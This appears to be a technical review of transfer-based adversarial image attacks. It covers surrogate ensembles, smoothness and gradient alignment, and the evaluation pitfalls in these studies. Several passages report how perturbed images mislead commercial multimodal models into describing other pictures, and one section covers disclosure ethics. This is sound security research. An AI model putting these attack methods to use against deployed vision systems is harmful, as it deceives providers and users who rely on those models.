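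In one experiment, researchers perturbed photographs until a network gave a chosen wrong label, then relabelled each photograph with that label. To a person, the whole collection looked mislabelled. A new network trained only on this collection still classified about 63% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten labels. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that really do go with the chosen labels. The original perturbations also transferred best to the network designs that learned most from such a collection.

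If shared features cause transfer, it should be strongest between models that learn similar features. Awad and colleagues' experiments fit this prediction. With ordinary training, perturbations transferred unusually well from DenseNet-121 to the larger DenseNet-201, from the smallest EfficientNet to the largest, and from a tiny vision transformer to a bigger one.

The shared features may also be robust and visible. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that targeted perturbations looked more like the target object when computed on more surrogates. With 64 surrogates and a very large budget of 64/255, they could make out cat fur, antlers and feathers. Fragile patterns may explain much of the transfer between two ordinary networks, but a perturbation that misleads dozens of them apparently also uses features that people recognise.

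### Gradient alignment and smoothness

Features are hard to measure directly, but *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2019) related transfer to two quantities researchers can compute. Perturbations transferred better when the gradients of surrogate and target pointed in similar directions and worse when the surrogate's loss was more complex, with many separate peaks.

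Researchers usually use cosine similarity to measure how well two gradients align. In the linear example, the gradients of the scores are the weights. The cosine similarity to the target's gradient is 0.5 for A and 0.87 for the average of A and B.

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) paired gradient similarity with a measure of smoothness: σ, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the image. When σ is large, the gradient turns quickly as the image changes, so the direction computed at one point soon becomes outdated. The linear scores in the earlier example have no curvature, so alignment alone determined the result.

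Building on earlier work, they proved a lower bound on the probability that one perturbation misleads both models. For an accurate surrogate and an effective attack, it has the form

probability of transfer ≥ C − k · √(1 − S)

where S is the lowest gradient similarity over the data, k is positive, and C is larger for smoother surrogates. Because S describes the worst image, the bound can be far below the success rate that an attacker actually gets. It is more useful for identifying what to improve than for predicting results.

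Zhang and colleagues studied how the two factors interact using adversarial training, which trains a model on correctly labelled images perturbed to mislead it. If the loss is at a minimum at the original image, the worst perturbation of length ε raises it by approximately ½σε², so training against such perturbations pushes σ down. As the ε used in training increased, σ fell steeply at first and then levelled off, while gradient similarity to ordinary target models declined gradually. Compared with no adversarial training, a small ε made attacks from the surrogate succeed more often, and a large ε made them succeed less often.

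The team suspected that gradient similarity declines because adversarial training changes the distribution of the training data. To test this, they altered training data in four common ways. Blending pairs of images, pasting part of one image into another, and replacing firm labels with less certain ones all reduced gradient similarity considerably, while masking out a region had little effect.

Making a surrogate smoother is not enough to improve transfer. Softened labels made the surrogates smoother on both image datasets, but with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, even the mildest softening reduced the success rate against VGG-16 from 71.4% to 44.8%.

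Training surrogates with a penalty on steep gradients with respect to the image made them very smooth. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for model parameters whose neighbours also have a low loss, produced less smooth surrogates whose gradients agreed better with those of other models. It did better in almost every comparison on CIFAR-10 but did worse in most of them on ImageNette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet. The best surrogates overall came from combining it with a penalty on how steeply the model's raw scores change. Under a budget of 8/255, they raised the success rate of a plain iterated attack against VGG-16 from 71.4% to 96.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 28.7% to 76.6% on ImageNette.

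These experiments are good evidence that smoothness and alignment both matter and that improving one can damage the other. They are less helpful for choosing a surrogate for an unknown target, because measuring gradient similarity requires the target's gradients, which the team had because it compared its own models with one another. Both image datasets have only ten labels. An earlier study of commercial cloud services concluded that trial and error was the only way to find a good surrogate.

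### Flat regions and diverse surrogates

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, combined the flatness of the loss around an adversarial image with the choice of surrogates in a single bound. Without its constants, the bound is

failure on targets ≤ failure on surrogates + sharpness + discrepancy + sampling error

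Sharpness is how much the attack's loss can worsen when the image changes slightly. Sampling error shrinks as the attacker adds surrogates. Discrepancy is the largest difference between how surrogates and targets respond to images that already mislead the surrogates.

Ordinary learning theory leaves out the discrepancy term because it assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. In a transfer attack, the examples are models. A ResNet-50 surrogate and a vision transformer target may be trained on the same images, but they differ in design and training method, so a bound that assumes they come from one distribution can be misleading. The attacker can't calculate the discrepancy without the target, but can try to keep it small by using surrogates with different weaknesses.

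The team built an attack called DRAP on this idea. They started from five models: two ordinary convolutional networks, an ordinary vision transformer and two adversarially trained models. They trained each for another 40 rounds and saved a copy after every round, which gave 200 surrogates. The attack applies RAP's search for flat regions to these one at a time.

The table gives the average success rates, in per cent, of untargeted attacks on 31 targets with a budget of 4/255. "Transformers" includes related designs. SIA applies different transformations to different regions of the image.

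| Attack | Ordinary convolutional networks | Ordinary transformers | Robust convolutional networks | Robust transformers | All 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 55.1 | 23.2 | 16.6 | 13.3 | 30.1 |
| RAP | 45.2 | 19.5 | 15.2 | 12.0 | 25.4 |
| SIA | 82.9 | 49.2 | 17.5 | 12.8 | 45.1 |
| DRAP without the flatness step | 77.7 | 36.3 | 24.1 | 20.0 | 43.6 |
| DRAP | 80.3 | 42.6 | 24.9 | 20.2 | 46.2 |

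DRAP leads SIA by only 1.1 points overall. It does better against robust models and worse against ordinary ones. The comparison also favours DRAP, because it used 200 further-trained copies of the five original models, while the other three attacks in the table used the originals.

Flatness seems to contribute less than the paper's title suggests. Removing the flatness step costs DRAP about 2.5 points overall, but even without it DRAP is 13.5 points ahead of the momentum attack run on the original five models. RAP, which searches for flat regions using the same five models, does worse than the momentum attack. Most of DRAP's gain therefore probably comes from its larger set of surrogates and the way it moves through them.

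DRAP's advantage is much clearer in targeted attacks. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, it produced the attacker's chosen label 43.5% of the time, compared with 29.4% for SIA. Most of the older methods never produced the chosen label on an adversarially trained model.

### From one surrogate to 64

Liu and colleagues, a different team from the one that introduced ensemble attacks in 2016, studied how much an attacker gains from each additional surrogate. They collected 64 public image classifiers, from AlexNet to recent vision transformers, and ran targeted attacks that minimise the average loss

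(1/T) Σᵢ L(fᵢ(x′), y*)

over T of them. They increased T from 1 to 64 by repeated doubling and picked the members of each ensemble at random. The attacks used 100 photographs, five chosen labels (cat, car, ship, deer and bird), 40 steps and a budget of 8/255. The seven target models included Swin and ConvNeXt, recent designs that the team had kept out of the ensemble.

The results roughly followed a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of T:

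success rate = α · log T + C

Each doubling of the ensemble therefore adds about the same number of percentage points. Going from 32 surrogates to 64 helps about as much as going from one to two, but requires 32 more models instead of one. The paper calls this exponential convergence, which is misleading because, under the formula, equal gains require exponentially more surrogates.

The constant C varied with the target model, the chosen label and the attack's settings. For a given label, the slope α appeared to depend only on the target's architecture. Small ensembles gave erratic results because the outcome depended heavily on which models were in them. The mean squared error of the fitted lines was between 0.0023 and 0.0040, or a typical error of five or six percentage points.

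The straight line can't continue forever, because no success rate exceeds 100%. Untargeted attacks reached 100% so easily that the team had to reduce the perturbation budget to 2/255 to see a trend. With only seven ensemble sizes, a curve that gradually flattens might also fit the targeted results, so the formula is a poor basis for predicting the success rate with 1,000 surrogates.

#### What the theorem assumes

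The paper also proves that, as the number of surrogates T grows, the image that is best for the surrogates approaches the image that would be best for the whole population of models. The distance between the two images shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, and the difference in their average loss over the population shrinks in proportion to 1/T. For cross-entropy loss, that difference is about D/(2T), where D is the number of pixel values.

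The theorem assumes that the surrogates are drawn independently from one distribution of models, and its conclusion about attack success applies to a target only if the target comes from the same distribution. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not meet these conditions. Their surrogates are public models trained largely on the same images, including eight versions of RegNet and seven of VGG, and they deliberately chose targets that differ from the surrogates. They therefore treat the theorem as a sign of convergence, and the logarithmic formula as a separate, empirical finding.

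Two further problems limit what the theorem can explain. Its proof sets the gradient of the loss to zero at the best image, but the best image within a perturbation budget often lies at the edge of that budget, where a larger perturbation would still lower the loss. The formula is also far from accurate at the sizes tested. With 150,528 pixel values and 64 surrogates, D/(2T) is about 1,176, while the losses in the experiments were between 0 and 10.

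#### When gradients cancel

Adding surrogates can also make the attack harder to compute. In the linear example, A's third weight is 1 and B's is −2, so they partly cancel in the average. As the team increased the ensemble from one model to 30, the average gradient in the momentum attack shrank towards zero. They suspect the gradients of ordinary models point in largely random directions. The average of 30 unrelated directions, each of length 1, has a length of about 0.18.

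The momentum attack uses only signs, so the image keeps changing even when the gradient is small. But when large contributions nearly cancel, a small remainder determines the sign, and the next step may easily reverse it. The team attributes the attack's stagnation to this conflict between gradients.

In their main experiments, they avoided the problem by using the common weakness attack (CWA), which favours images that are close to a good solution for every surrogate and lie in a flat region. They combined it with a method that averages gradients over copies of the image with altered frequencies. The straight-line trend appeared with CWA and with another method designed to reduce variation between gradients. The momentum attack also improved with more surrogates, but it did worse and didn't follow the line. The formula therefore holds for ensembles only with certain attack algorithms.

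#### Defended and commercial models

The same images also transferred to six defended targets. Two were adversarially trained, and the other four cleaned the image before classifying it. The success rate again rose roughly in line with log T. The reported gains from a larger ensemble were more than 20% against the adversarially trained models, more than 30% against DiffPure (which cleans images with a generative model), and more than 70% against an older denoiser. These figures measure how much the attack improved, so a large gain does not by itself mean that a defence failed.

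The team then tested multimodal language models, which can describe images in words. Images computed on the 64 classifiers misled three open models. Larger ensembles again succeeded more often, though how much they helped differed widely between models. For commercial models, the team switched to 12 surrogates of the CLIP type, which turn images into embeddings that can be compared with text. The attack moved the image's embedding towards that of a picture of the chosen object, instead of raising a label's score.

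GPT-4 judged the answers by two tests. The looser test required the description to mention the chosen object, and the stricter test also required it not to mention noise or poor image quality. The table gives average success rates under the looser test, in per cent, for the six commercial models, all from 2024 or earlier.

| Model | Budget 8/255, five objects | Budget 16/255, five objects | Budget 16/255, car only |
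|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47 | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 86 | 55 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38 | 73 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32 | 78 | 50 |
| Hunyuan-Vision | 47 | 84 | 53 |
| Qwen-VL Plus | 58 | 86 | 54 |

The paper's main claim, a success rate of more than 90% against GPT-4o, is true for cats, ships and birds but not for deer or cars, and only with the doubled budget and the looser test. With a budget of 8/255 and the stricter test, the rate was above 30% for most objects. The results are still serious because the attacks required no access to the commercial models' parameters or training data.

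### Do robust models make better surrogates?

Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training, which is mainly a defence, makes a model a better surrogate. In November 2025, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* reported no clear correlation between a surrogate's robustness and how well its perturbations transfer. A month later, Awad and colleagues concluded that robust models make better surrogates.

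Those two conclusions come from different comparisons. Awad's group compared ordinary models with adversarially trained ones of the same architecture. In the November experiment, which used only defended models, researchers ranked 68 CIFAR-10 models by robustness, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used it to attack the other defended models. For nine attack methods, the correlations between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. With only ten surrogates, correlations of that size are consistent with either no relationship or a moderate one. Both conclusions could be true if some robustness helps and further robustness makes little difference.

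The rest of the November results do compare defended surrogates with ordinary ones, and here there is a real conflict. The table shows the target's average error rate in per cent, so a higher number means a more successful attack. The rows for RobustBench, a public collection of defended models, come from the November study and use a defended surrogate of moderate robustness.

| Test | Attack budget | Ordinary target, ordinary surrogate | Ordinary target, robust surrogate | Robust target, ordinary surrogate | Robust target, robust surrogate |
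|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues, ImageNet | 16/255 | 67.1 | 73.4 | 51.9 | 86.8 |
| RobustBench, ImageNet | 4/255 | 57.4 | 32.4 | 30.0 | 32.6 |
| RobustBench, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 77.4 | 26.8 | 14.8 | 21.3 |

In all the studies, robust surrogates worked better than ordinary ones against robust targets. The difference was small in the November ImageNet tests, where the defended targets already misclassified 28.3% of unaltered images. Results against ordinary targets conflict, with robust surrogates doing slightly better in Awad's tests and far worse in the November ones.

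The most likely reason is that "robust" refers to different amounts of adversarial training. Awad's group trained its models against perturbations of only 2/255. RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under perturbations of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and developers probably trained many of those models against perturbations that large. This matches Zhang and colleagues' finding that a little adversarial training improves a surrogate and a lot makes it worse.

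The attack budgets also differ, which probably widens the gap. In Zhang's ImageNette tests, using an adversarially trained surrogate raised success against VGG-16 from 11.2% to 14.7% at a budget of 4/255, but from 61.7% to 96.5% at 16/255. On CIFAR-10, using an adversarially trained surrogate lowered success against DenseNet-121 from 70.7% to 65.3% at 4/255. Perturbations from a robust surrogate may need a larger budget to take effect, and Awad's attack had four times the budget of the November ImageNet attacks.

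*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* tests nine attacks, one of which, LGV, provides an informal check. LGV continues to train the surrogate at a high learning rate before computing the perturbation, which may undo some of the surrogate's adversarial training. With the moderately defended surrogate, LGV raised the error rate of ordinary CIFAR-10 targets to 91.9%, while none of the other eight attacks raised it above 30%.

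Awad and colleagues offer an explanation for their result. They mapped which pixels most influenced a DenseNet's classification of an ostrich photograph. The robust version relied on the head, body and legs, and the ordinary version on feather texture and patches of background. If most models use the bird's shape in some way, a perturbation that disrupts it should transfer widely. The explanation is plausible, but a few such maps can't establish it, and it doesn't explain why strongly robust surrogates perform poorly against ordinary targets. Those surrogates may have stopped using the fragile patterns that ordinary models still depend on, as the account of Ilyas and colleagues would predict.

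Settling the question would require varying the training and attack budgets together on ImageNet, with the same architectures throughout. Zhang's group varied both budgets on smaller tasks and found that the best training budget depended on the attack budget and the dataset. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target is defended therefore has a reason to put both kinds of model in the ensemble, as Zheng and colleagues did.

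## Checking a perturbation against a target that cannot be inspected

An image that misleads an ensemble of surrogates may still fail against the target, because the attacker designed it to mislead those surrogates. The only direct check is to send the image to the target and look at its output. Researchers measure transfer the same way, and their choices of images, budgets and scoring can change the success rate severalfold.

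### What a fair test requires

Suppose a target mislabels 20 of 100 unaltered photographs, and 50 of the same 100 after an attack. Counting every wrong answer gives a success rate of 50%. If the original 20 are among the 50, the attack changed 30 of the 80 correct answers, or 37.5%. A fair test therefore uses only photographs that the target labelled correctly beforehand. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, used 500 photographs that all their surrogates and targets labelled correctly. (They are a different team from the one behind the benchmark of transfer attacks.)

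A correct answer can also change for reasons unrelated to the surrogate. Strong noise degrades a picture, and any sticker hides part of the object. The test therefore needs a control, either random noise of the same size or an ordinary sticker of the same size in the same place. The difference between the two success rates shows how much the computed pattern contributed.

An attacker who wants to reuse one perturbation on many photographs must test it on photographs that were not used to compute it. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) reports success against GPT-4o on 85.5% of the photographs used to compute the perturbation and 61.7% of new ones.

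The attack also has to work after the image is saved as a file and processed by the service, which a test on uncompressed pixel values in memory does not check. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) computed images that make commercial multimodal models describe a different picture, and tested 100 of them after common kinds of processing. JPEG compression at quality 75 made little difference, with the success rate going from 82% to 80% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 43% to 48% on GPT-5.4. A slight blur reduced the rates to 29% and 3%. Cropping the edges and enlarging the rest did not weaken the attack.

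### How checking becomes querying

In a strict transfer attack, the target's answers have no influence on the image. If the attacker prepares n candidate images, and each has an independent probability p of misleading the target, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each candidate has a p = 10% chance of fooling the target, and the candidates succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of 20 works is about 88%. Candidates computed on the same surrogates tend to fail together, so the real chance is lower. An attacker who tries all 20 and keeps the one that works has carried out a query attack with 20 queries. A test should therefore report how many images the researchers sent, including the failures.

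Querying the target can also improve the surrogate. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, altered photographs by varying amounts and queried the target to find pairs of similar images that it labelled differently. These images show where the target's boundary between two categories lies. Training surrogates on 10,000 such images per category improved the attack by 5.1 percentage points over the version without queries.

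Researchers may also query the target when they tune an attack. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) chose three of their attack's settings by measuring success on six commercial models, then reported their main results on the same six. They tested 12 combinations of settings on 100 image pairs, which took about 7,200 answers from the models. An attacker who couldn't query the models would have had to guess the settings.

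The tuning probably didn't inflate the results much. The tuned attack succeeded on 85.5% of the 100 pairs and 75.0% of the full set of 1,000, probably because the 100 pairs were easier rather than because the attack was overfitted to them. Two older attacks that the team hadn't tuned this way also fell by about ten points. When the team later tested five newer models that it hadn't used for tuning, the attack's lead over the best older method grew from 16.1 points to 21.5.

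### Four cloud services

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) is the main study of transfer to commercial image-labelling services. It tested Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's AWS Rekognition, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud. The surrogates differed in architecture, depth, training data and whether they had been pretrained on a large image collection. Combining them with nine attack algorithms gave 180 settings. Each setting was applied to 200 photographs, producing 36,000 adversarial images in total.

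Scoring the answers was difficult because the services don't return one label from a known list. For a photograph of a baseball, AWS returned "Sports" with 91.7% confidence, "Sphere" with 86.7% and "Baseball" with 78.9%. This is reasonable, but a test that looked only at the top label would count it as an error. The label sets also differ between services and from the ten ImageNet categories the team trained its surrogates on. One service might return "gun" where the surrogate returns "weapon".

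The team read the labels each service returned for the unaltered photographs and listed the acceptable ones for each category. They ignored labels with less than 50% confidence on Google and AWS, and less than 10% on Alibaba and Baidu, which attach low confidence to many of their labels. An adversarial image counted as misclassified if no acceptable label met the threshold. It counted as matched if the service returned a label for the same wrong category that the surrogate had predicted. An image could be matched without being misclassified if the service returned both an acceptable label and the wrong one.

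These rules make the results depend on human choices. If the list of accepted labels is too short, correct answers are counted as errors, and if it is too long, some real errors are missed. An attack can also count as a success when it only lowers the confidence in "baseball" from 51% to 49%. The misclassification rate includes photographs that the service would have misclassified without an attack, so it may overstate the attack's success.

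Mao's group fitted linear regressions to separate the effects of service, surrogate and algorithm. The table shows misclassification rates in per cent. The average covers all settings with ResNet surrogates. The two columns for FGSM, the single-step attack, contain estimates obtained by adding the regression coefficients for pretrained surrogates.

| Service | Average | FGSM on ResNet (estimate) | FGSM on VGG-16 (estimate) | Random noise |
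|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2 | 29 | 45 | 39.1 |
| Baidu | 19.3 | 25 | 42 | 36.7 |
| AWS | 7.1 | 13 | 29 | 16.5 |
| Alibaba | 6.4 | 12 | 30 | 25.4 |

The team made the noise by randomly raising or lowering every pixel value by a tenth of the brightness range. They redrew it up to 1,000 times until it misled the surrogate, so they used the surrogate to select the noise but did not use its gradient. This noise did better than the average attack on every service and better than the estimate for FGSM on ResNet, but FGSM on VGG-16 beat it by 5 to 13 points. Without the noise column, a reader would credit the gradient with much of the success that noise of the same strength also achieves. The perturbation budget was also large, at 25.5/255, and left faint but visible patterns.

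The same experiment on gender classification gave lower rates. AWS, Baidu and Alibaba misclassified 3% to 8% of the altered photographs of women and 4% to 12% of those of men. Google did not offer gender classification.

### Laboratory conclusions on real services

Several conclusions from laboratory studies did not carry over to the cloud services.

| Laboratory conclusion | Result on the cloud services |
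|---|---|
| Single-step attacks transfer better than iterated ones | Held |
| Targeted attacks almost never transfer | Partly held: matching rates averaged 3% to 10% |
| Simpler surrogates work better | Failed for objects: three depths of ResNet did equally well |
| VGG networks are the best surrogates | Failed: no family was consistently best |
| A wider gap between the top two raw scores helps | Failed on AWS and Alibaba |
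| A larger maximum change helps | Partly held: the overall size of the perturbation mattered more |

The last row may explain the first, since FGSM's perturbations can be larger overall than an iterated attack's under the same maximum. Mao and colleagues measured overall size by the ℓ₂ norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes. Its correlation with the misclassification rate was above 0.8, compared with at most 0.41 for the maximum norm. Several of the attacks shared the same maximum, which limited the second correlation. The noise experiment is better evidence that size matters, because its large perturbations had high success rates without using a gradient.

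Raw scores are a poor measure of an attack's strength because their scale is arbitrary. Doubling the weights of a network's last layer doubles every raw score without changing any label. Mao and colleagues found that the gap between the top two probabilities predicted transfer much better than raw scores did.

The results on surrogates are less convincing. VGG-16 raised the misclassification rate by 7.8 points over VGG-11, while VGG-13 and VGG-19 made no difference. The team concluded that a medium depth is best, but since only VGG-16 helped, the benefit could be peculiar to that one pretrained network. For FGSM at least, the VGG-16 estimates are also hard to reconcile with the finding that no family is consistently best.

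Pretraining made the surrogates about 5% more accurate. On objects, it slightly lowered the misclassification rate but raised the matching rate. If more accurate surrogates were more similar to the target, both rates should have risen. The team concluded that similarity between models is not one well-defined quantity.

They also advised attackers to start from photographs that the surrogate already mislabels, since attacks on these succeeded more often. But the services may also have mislabelled these photographs before the attack. Only a comparison restricted to photographs that the services originally labelled correctly could show whether starting from such photographs makes the attack itself more effective.

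### What the attacker is assumed to know

Suya's survey had already noted that surrogates usually learn from data much like the target's. Jalwana and colleagues found that in nearly all the earlier attacks they listed, the surrogate and target also used the same categories. An outsider would not know the target's training data or its categories.

To measure the value of this information, the team downloaded about two million images from sources such as Flickr and Google. They removed irrelevant pictures by hand from the categories they needed and trained surrogates on up to about 25 categories. They then trained generators to mislead these surrogates and tested the resulting perturbations on ordinary ImageNet models, which distinguish 1,000 categories.

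With three surrogates, the targets' accuracy fell by 33.6 percentage points when each surrogate had only two categories, 40.3 when it had 14, and 53.9 when it had about 25. A surrogate that only has to distinguish tanks from everything else can rely on a few crude cues, and removing those cues may not affect a model that has learned finer distinctions.

When the same three architectures shared all their training data and categories with the targets, accuracy fell by 57.8 points, only 3.9 more than with the 25-category surrogates. For two ensembles of four models, sharing them made a larger difference, at 10.4 and 13.8 points. Knowledge of the targets' data and categories therefore inflated the results, but attacks without it still lowered accuracy considerably. Data and categories changed together in this comparison, so it can't show which mattered more.

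Accuracy fell less under attack in models with few categories, and the team also concluded from this that such models are more robust. But a two-category model that guesses at random is still right about half the time, so its accuracy has less room to fall.

Even this study used the target models to make a design choice. The team compared two ways of feeding noise to its generators and kept the one that worked better against those models.

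### Smaller budgets and chosen labels

Wang, Zheng and colleagues suspected that the usual test, an untargeted attack with a budget of 16/255, measures damage to the picture as well as transfer. Their main alternative was to reduce the budget to 4/255. They also ran targeted attacks, since general damage is unlikely to produce one particular wrong label.

The table shows average success rates (%) for attacks computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested on ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B. PGD is essentially I-FGSM started from a random point within the budget. BFA, MEF and OPS are the feature, flat-region and transformation attacks from the earlier benchmark.

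| Attack | Any wrong label, 16/255 | Any wrong label, 4/255 | Chosen label, 16/255 | Chosen label, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEF | 49.4 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| BFA | 51.4 | 6.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| OPS | 71.9 | 14.3 | 11.7 | 0.3 |

Even at 16/255, OPS scores well below the 96.5% it averaged on undefended targets in the benchmark. The 2026 test excluded photographs that any of the models had already mislabelled, but it also used a different set of target models, so the exclusion can't explain the whole difference.

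The fall at 4/255 shows that these attacks depend heavily on a large budget, but not that their success at 16/255 came from general damage. PGD had the same maximum change as OPS and succeeded on only 6.2% of images, so a 16/255 budget alone is not enough to mislead these models. But PGD may use less of its budget overall, so random noise at full strength would have been a better control.

The targeted results probably understate how well targeted attacks transfer. These attacks ran for ten steps, whereas the earlier benchmark ran targeted attacks for 300. With a budget of 16/255, BFA produced the chosen label on only 27.0% of images even on the surrogate, so part of its failure on other models comes from stopping the attack too early.

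The perturbation budget may be relevant to the disagreement about robust surrogates. Plain PGD computed on an adversarially trained Swin-B misled ordinary models on 78.5% of images at 16/255, while PGD computed on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 misled an ordinary ResNet-50 on only 5.6% at 4/255. The two surrogates differ, but the results fit the suggestion that perturbations from robust models need a large budget to take effect.

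### M-Attack and the question of what counts as success

Since 2022, many researchers have turned from labelling services to commercial multimodal models, whose free-text answers make scoring even harder. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced M-Attack and reported success rates above 90% against GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1.

M-Attack perturbs a source picture to make the model recognise a target picture instead. At each step, it crops a random part of the source, enlarges it, and moves the crop's embedding towards that of the target picture in three CLIP models. Because the crops overlap but differ, recognisable details of the target picture build up in the perturbation. The perturbation budget is 16/255.

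Li's group asked the commercial model to describe both the adversarial image and the target picture. A GPT model then scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and they counted the attack as a success if the score was above 0.3. Yuan and colleagues used the same method and give the judge's instructions. A score between 0.3 and 0.5 means "related but not highly similar", and only scores above 0.5 indicate the same subject. The judge is also told not to penalise extra information that doesn't contradict the rest, so a description could pass while still mentioning the original subject.

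Li and colleagues also used a stricter measure, in which they wrote down several keywords for each target picture, such as "kid, eating, cake", and counted how many appeared in the model's description. The attack on GPT-4o succeeded in 95% of cases by the similarity score, but at least one keyword matched in 82%, more than half in 54%, and all in 13%. The attack usually changed what the model described, but the description seldom covered the whole target picture. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much harder to mislead, with success rates of 29% by the similarity score and 3% for all keywords. These results come from 100 images, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points.

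In May 2026, Yuan's group reran M-Attack alongside their own FRA-Attack on newer models, using 1,000 image pairs and four thresholds. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Attack and model | Above 0.3 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, GPT-5.4 | 55.4 | 23.4 | 10.4 | 0.3 |
| M-Attack, Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.5 | 49.2 | 29.1 | 3.0 |
| M-Attack, Gemini 3 Flash | 67.2 | 26.8 | 13.8 | 1.1 |
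| FRA-Attack, GPT-5.4 | 75.4 | 44.5 | 26.8 | 3.8 |
| FRA-Attack, Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 76.8 | 58.5 | 12.1 |
| FRA-Attack, Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4 | 50.8 | 32.5 | 4.0 |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 cuts M-Attack's success rate on GPT-5.4 by more than half. The 0.5 threshold is easier to justify because it roughly corresponds to naming the right subject. A threshold of 0.9 may be too strict, since two accurate descriptions of the same picture can differ in wording and detail. Scoring pairs of such descriptions would show the highest success rate an attack could reach.

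A lower limit is also needed. Four older attacks almost never reached 0.5 on the commercial models, so the judge rarely gave a failed attack credit there. On Gemma 3, an open model from Google, the same four attacks reached 0.5 in 9% to 16% of cases and 0.3 in 54% to 68%. Gemma 3's descriptions may resemble one another whatever the picture shows. Scoring the unaltered source picture against the target picture would show how much of a success rate comes from chance resemblance.

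FRA-Attack's success rate also rose with the perturbation budget. Using 100 pairs, Yuan and colleagues found that its average over the three models in the table was 4.0% at 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255.

### Commercial models in 2026

The most recent results come from August 2026, when Jia and colleagues tested their attack, IAU-FOA, on five models with 1,000 image pairs. The attack matches small regions of the two pictures as well as their overall embeddings, and varies brightness and colour balance while computing the perturbation. M-Attack-v2 is a successor to M-Attack, and MPCAttack combines features from several types of surrogate. Success rates are in per cent, and success required a similarity score of at least 0.5.

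| Model | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5 | 25.0 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3 | 31.5 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6 | 29.9 | 59.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9 | 68.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3 | 71.3 | 81.2 |

The measurements seem reasonably repeatable. On GPT-5.4, Jia's group measured 21.9% for M-Attack and 38.3% for M-Attack-v2, and Yuan's group measured 23.4% and 37.9%. Both groups used the same kind of judge, though, so their agreement doesn't show that the judge was accurate.

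Newer models are not consistently harder to mislead. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports that small GPT-5 models resisted altered pairs of images and texts better than small GPT-4.1 models did. But in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), the success rate rose from 69.2% on Claude 4.6 to 76.5% on Claude 4.7. M-Attack's success rate at the 0.3 threshold was 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 80.5% on Claude Opus 4.6. These two M-Attack tests used different image sets, but the difference is too large for sampling error alone to explain.

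Letting a model reason before it answers made little difference. Yuan's group measured 44.5% for FRA-Attack on GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning and 46.1% with it. They suggest that the attack corrupts the visual information before reasoning begins, so the model reasons from incorrect information.

### Permission and disclosure

In all these tests, researchers sent misleading images to services they didn't own. Mao and colleagues used the official interfaces, paid the normal fees, and told the companies about the experiment to let them avoid using the uploaded images. AWS and Baidu confirmed receiving the message.

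A provider's terms may forbid test attacks on its service, even by paying customers. A tester should first get written permission or work within the provider's published rules for security research. They should use their own account and images, keep the number of queries low, and stop if the test begins to affect other customers. They should also record the date and model version, because a provider can change the model without notice and make the result impossible to repeat.

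Disclosing a transferable attack is more complicated than disclosing an ordinary software flaw. A researcher who finds a software bug usually reports it to one company and waits for a fix before publishing. A transferable image can mislead models from several companies, and no single patch removes the weakness they share. The researcher therefore has to inform every affected provider and decide separately what to publish. Li's group released both its adversarial images and its code, which lets others check the results but also gives attackers a working tool. Publishing the test design and success rates while sharing the images only with providers and other researchers would reduce that risk but slow independent checks.

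## Making a perturbation survive printing, distance and light

When a perturbation is printed and put on an object, the printer, the camera and the target's own software all change it before it reaches the classifier.

### What the printer and the camera change

Printers can't reproduce every colour a screen can show, and they get many others slightly wrong. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, count such errors among the main obstacles to a physical attack. A camera may also miss a very faint change. The attacker also can't alter the background behind the object, which a perturbation of an image file normally covers.

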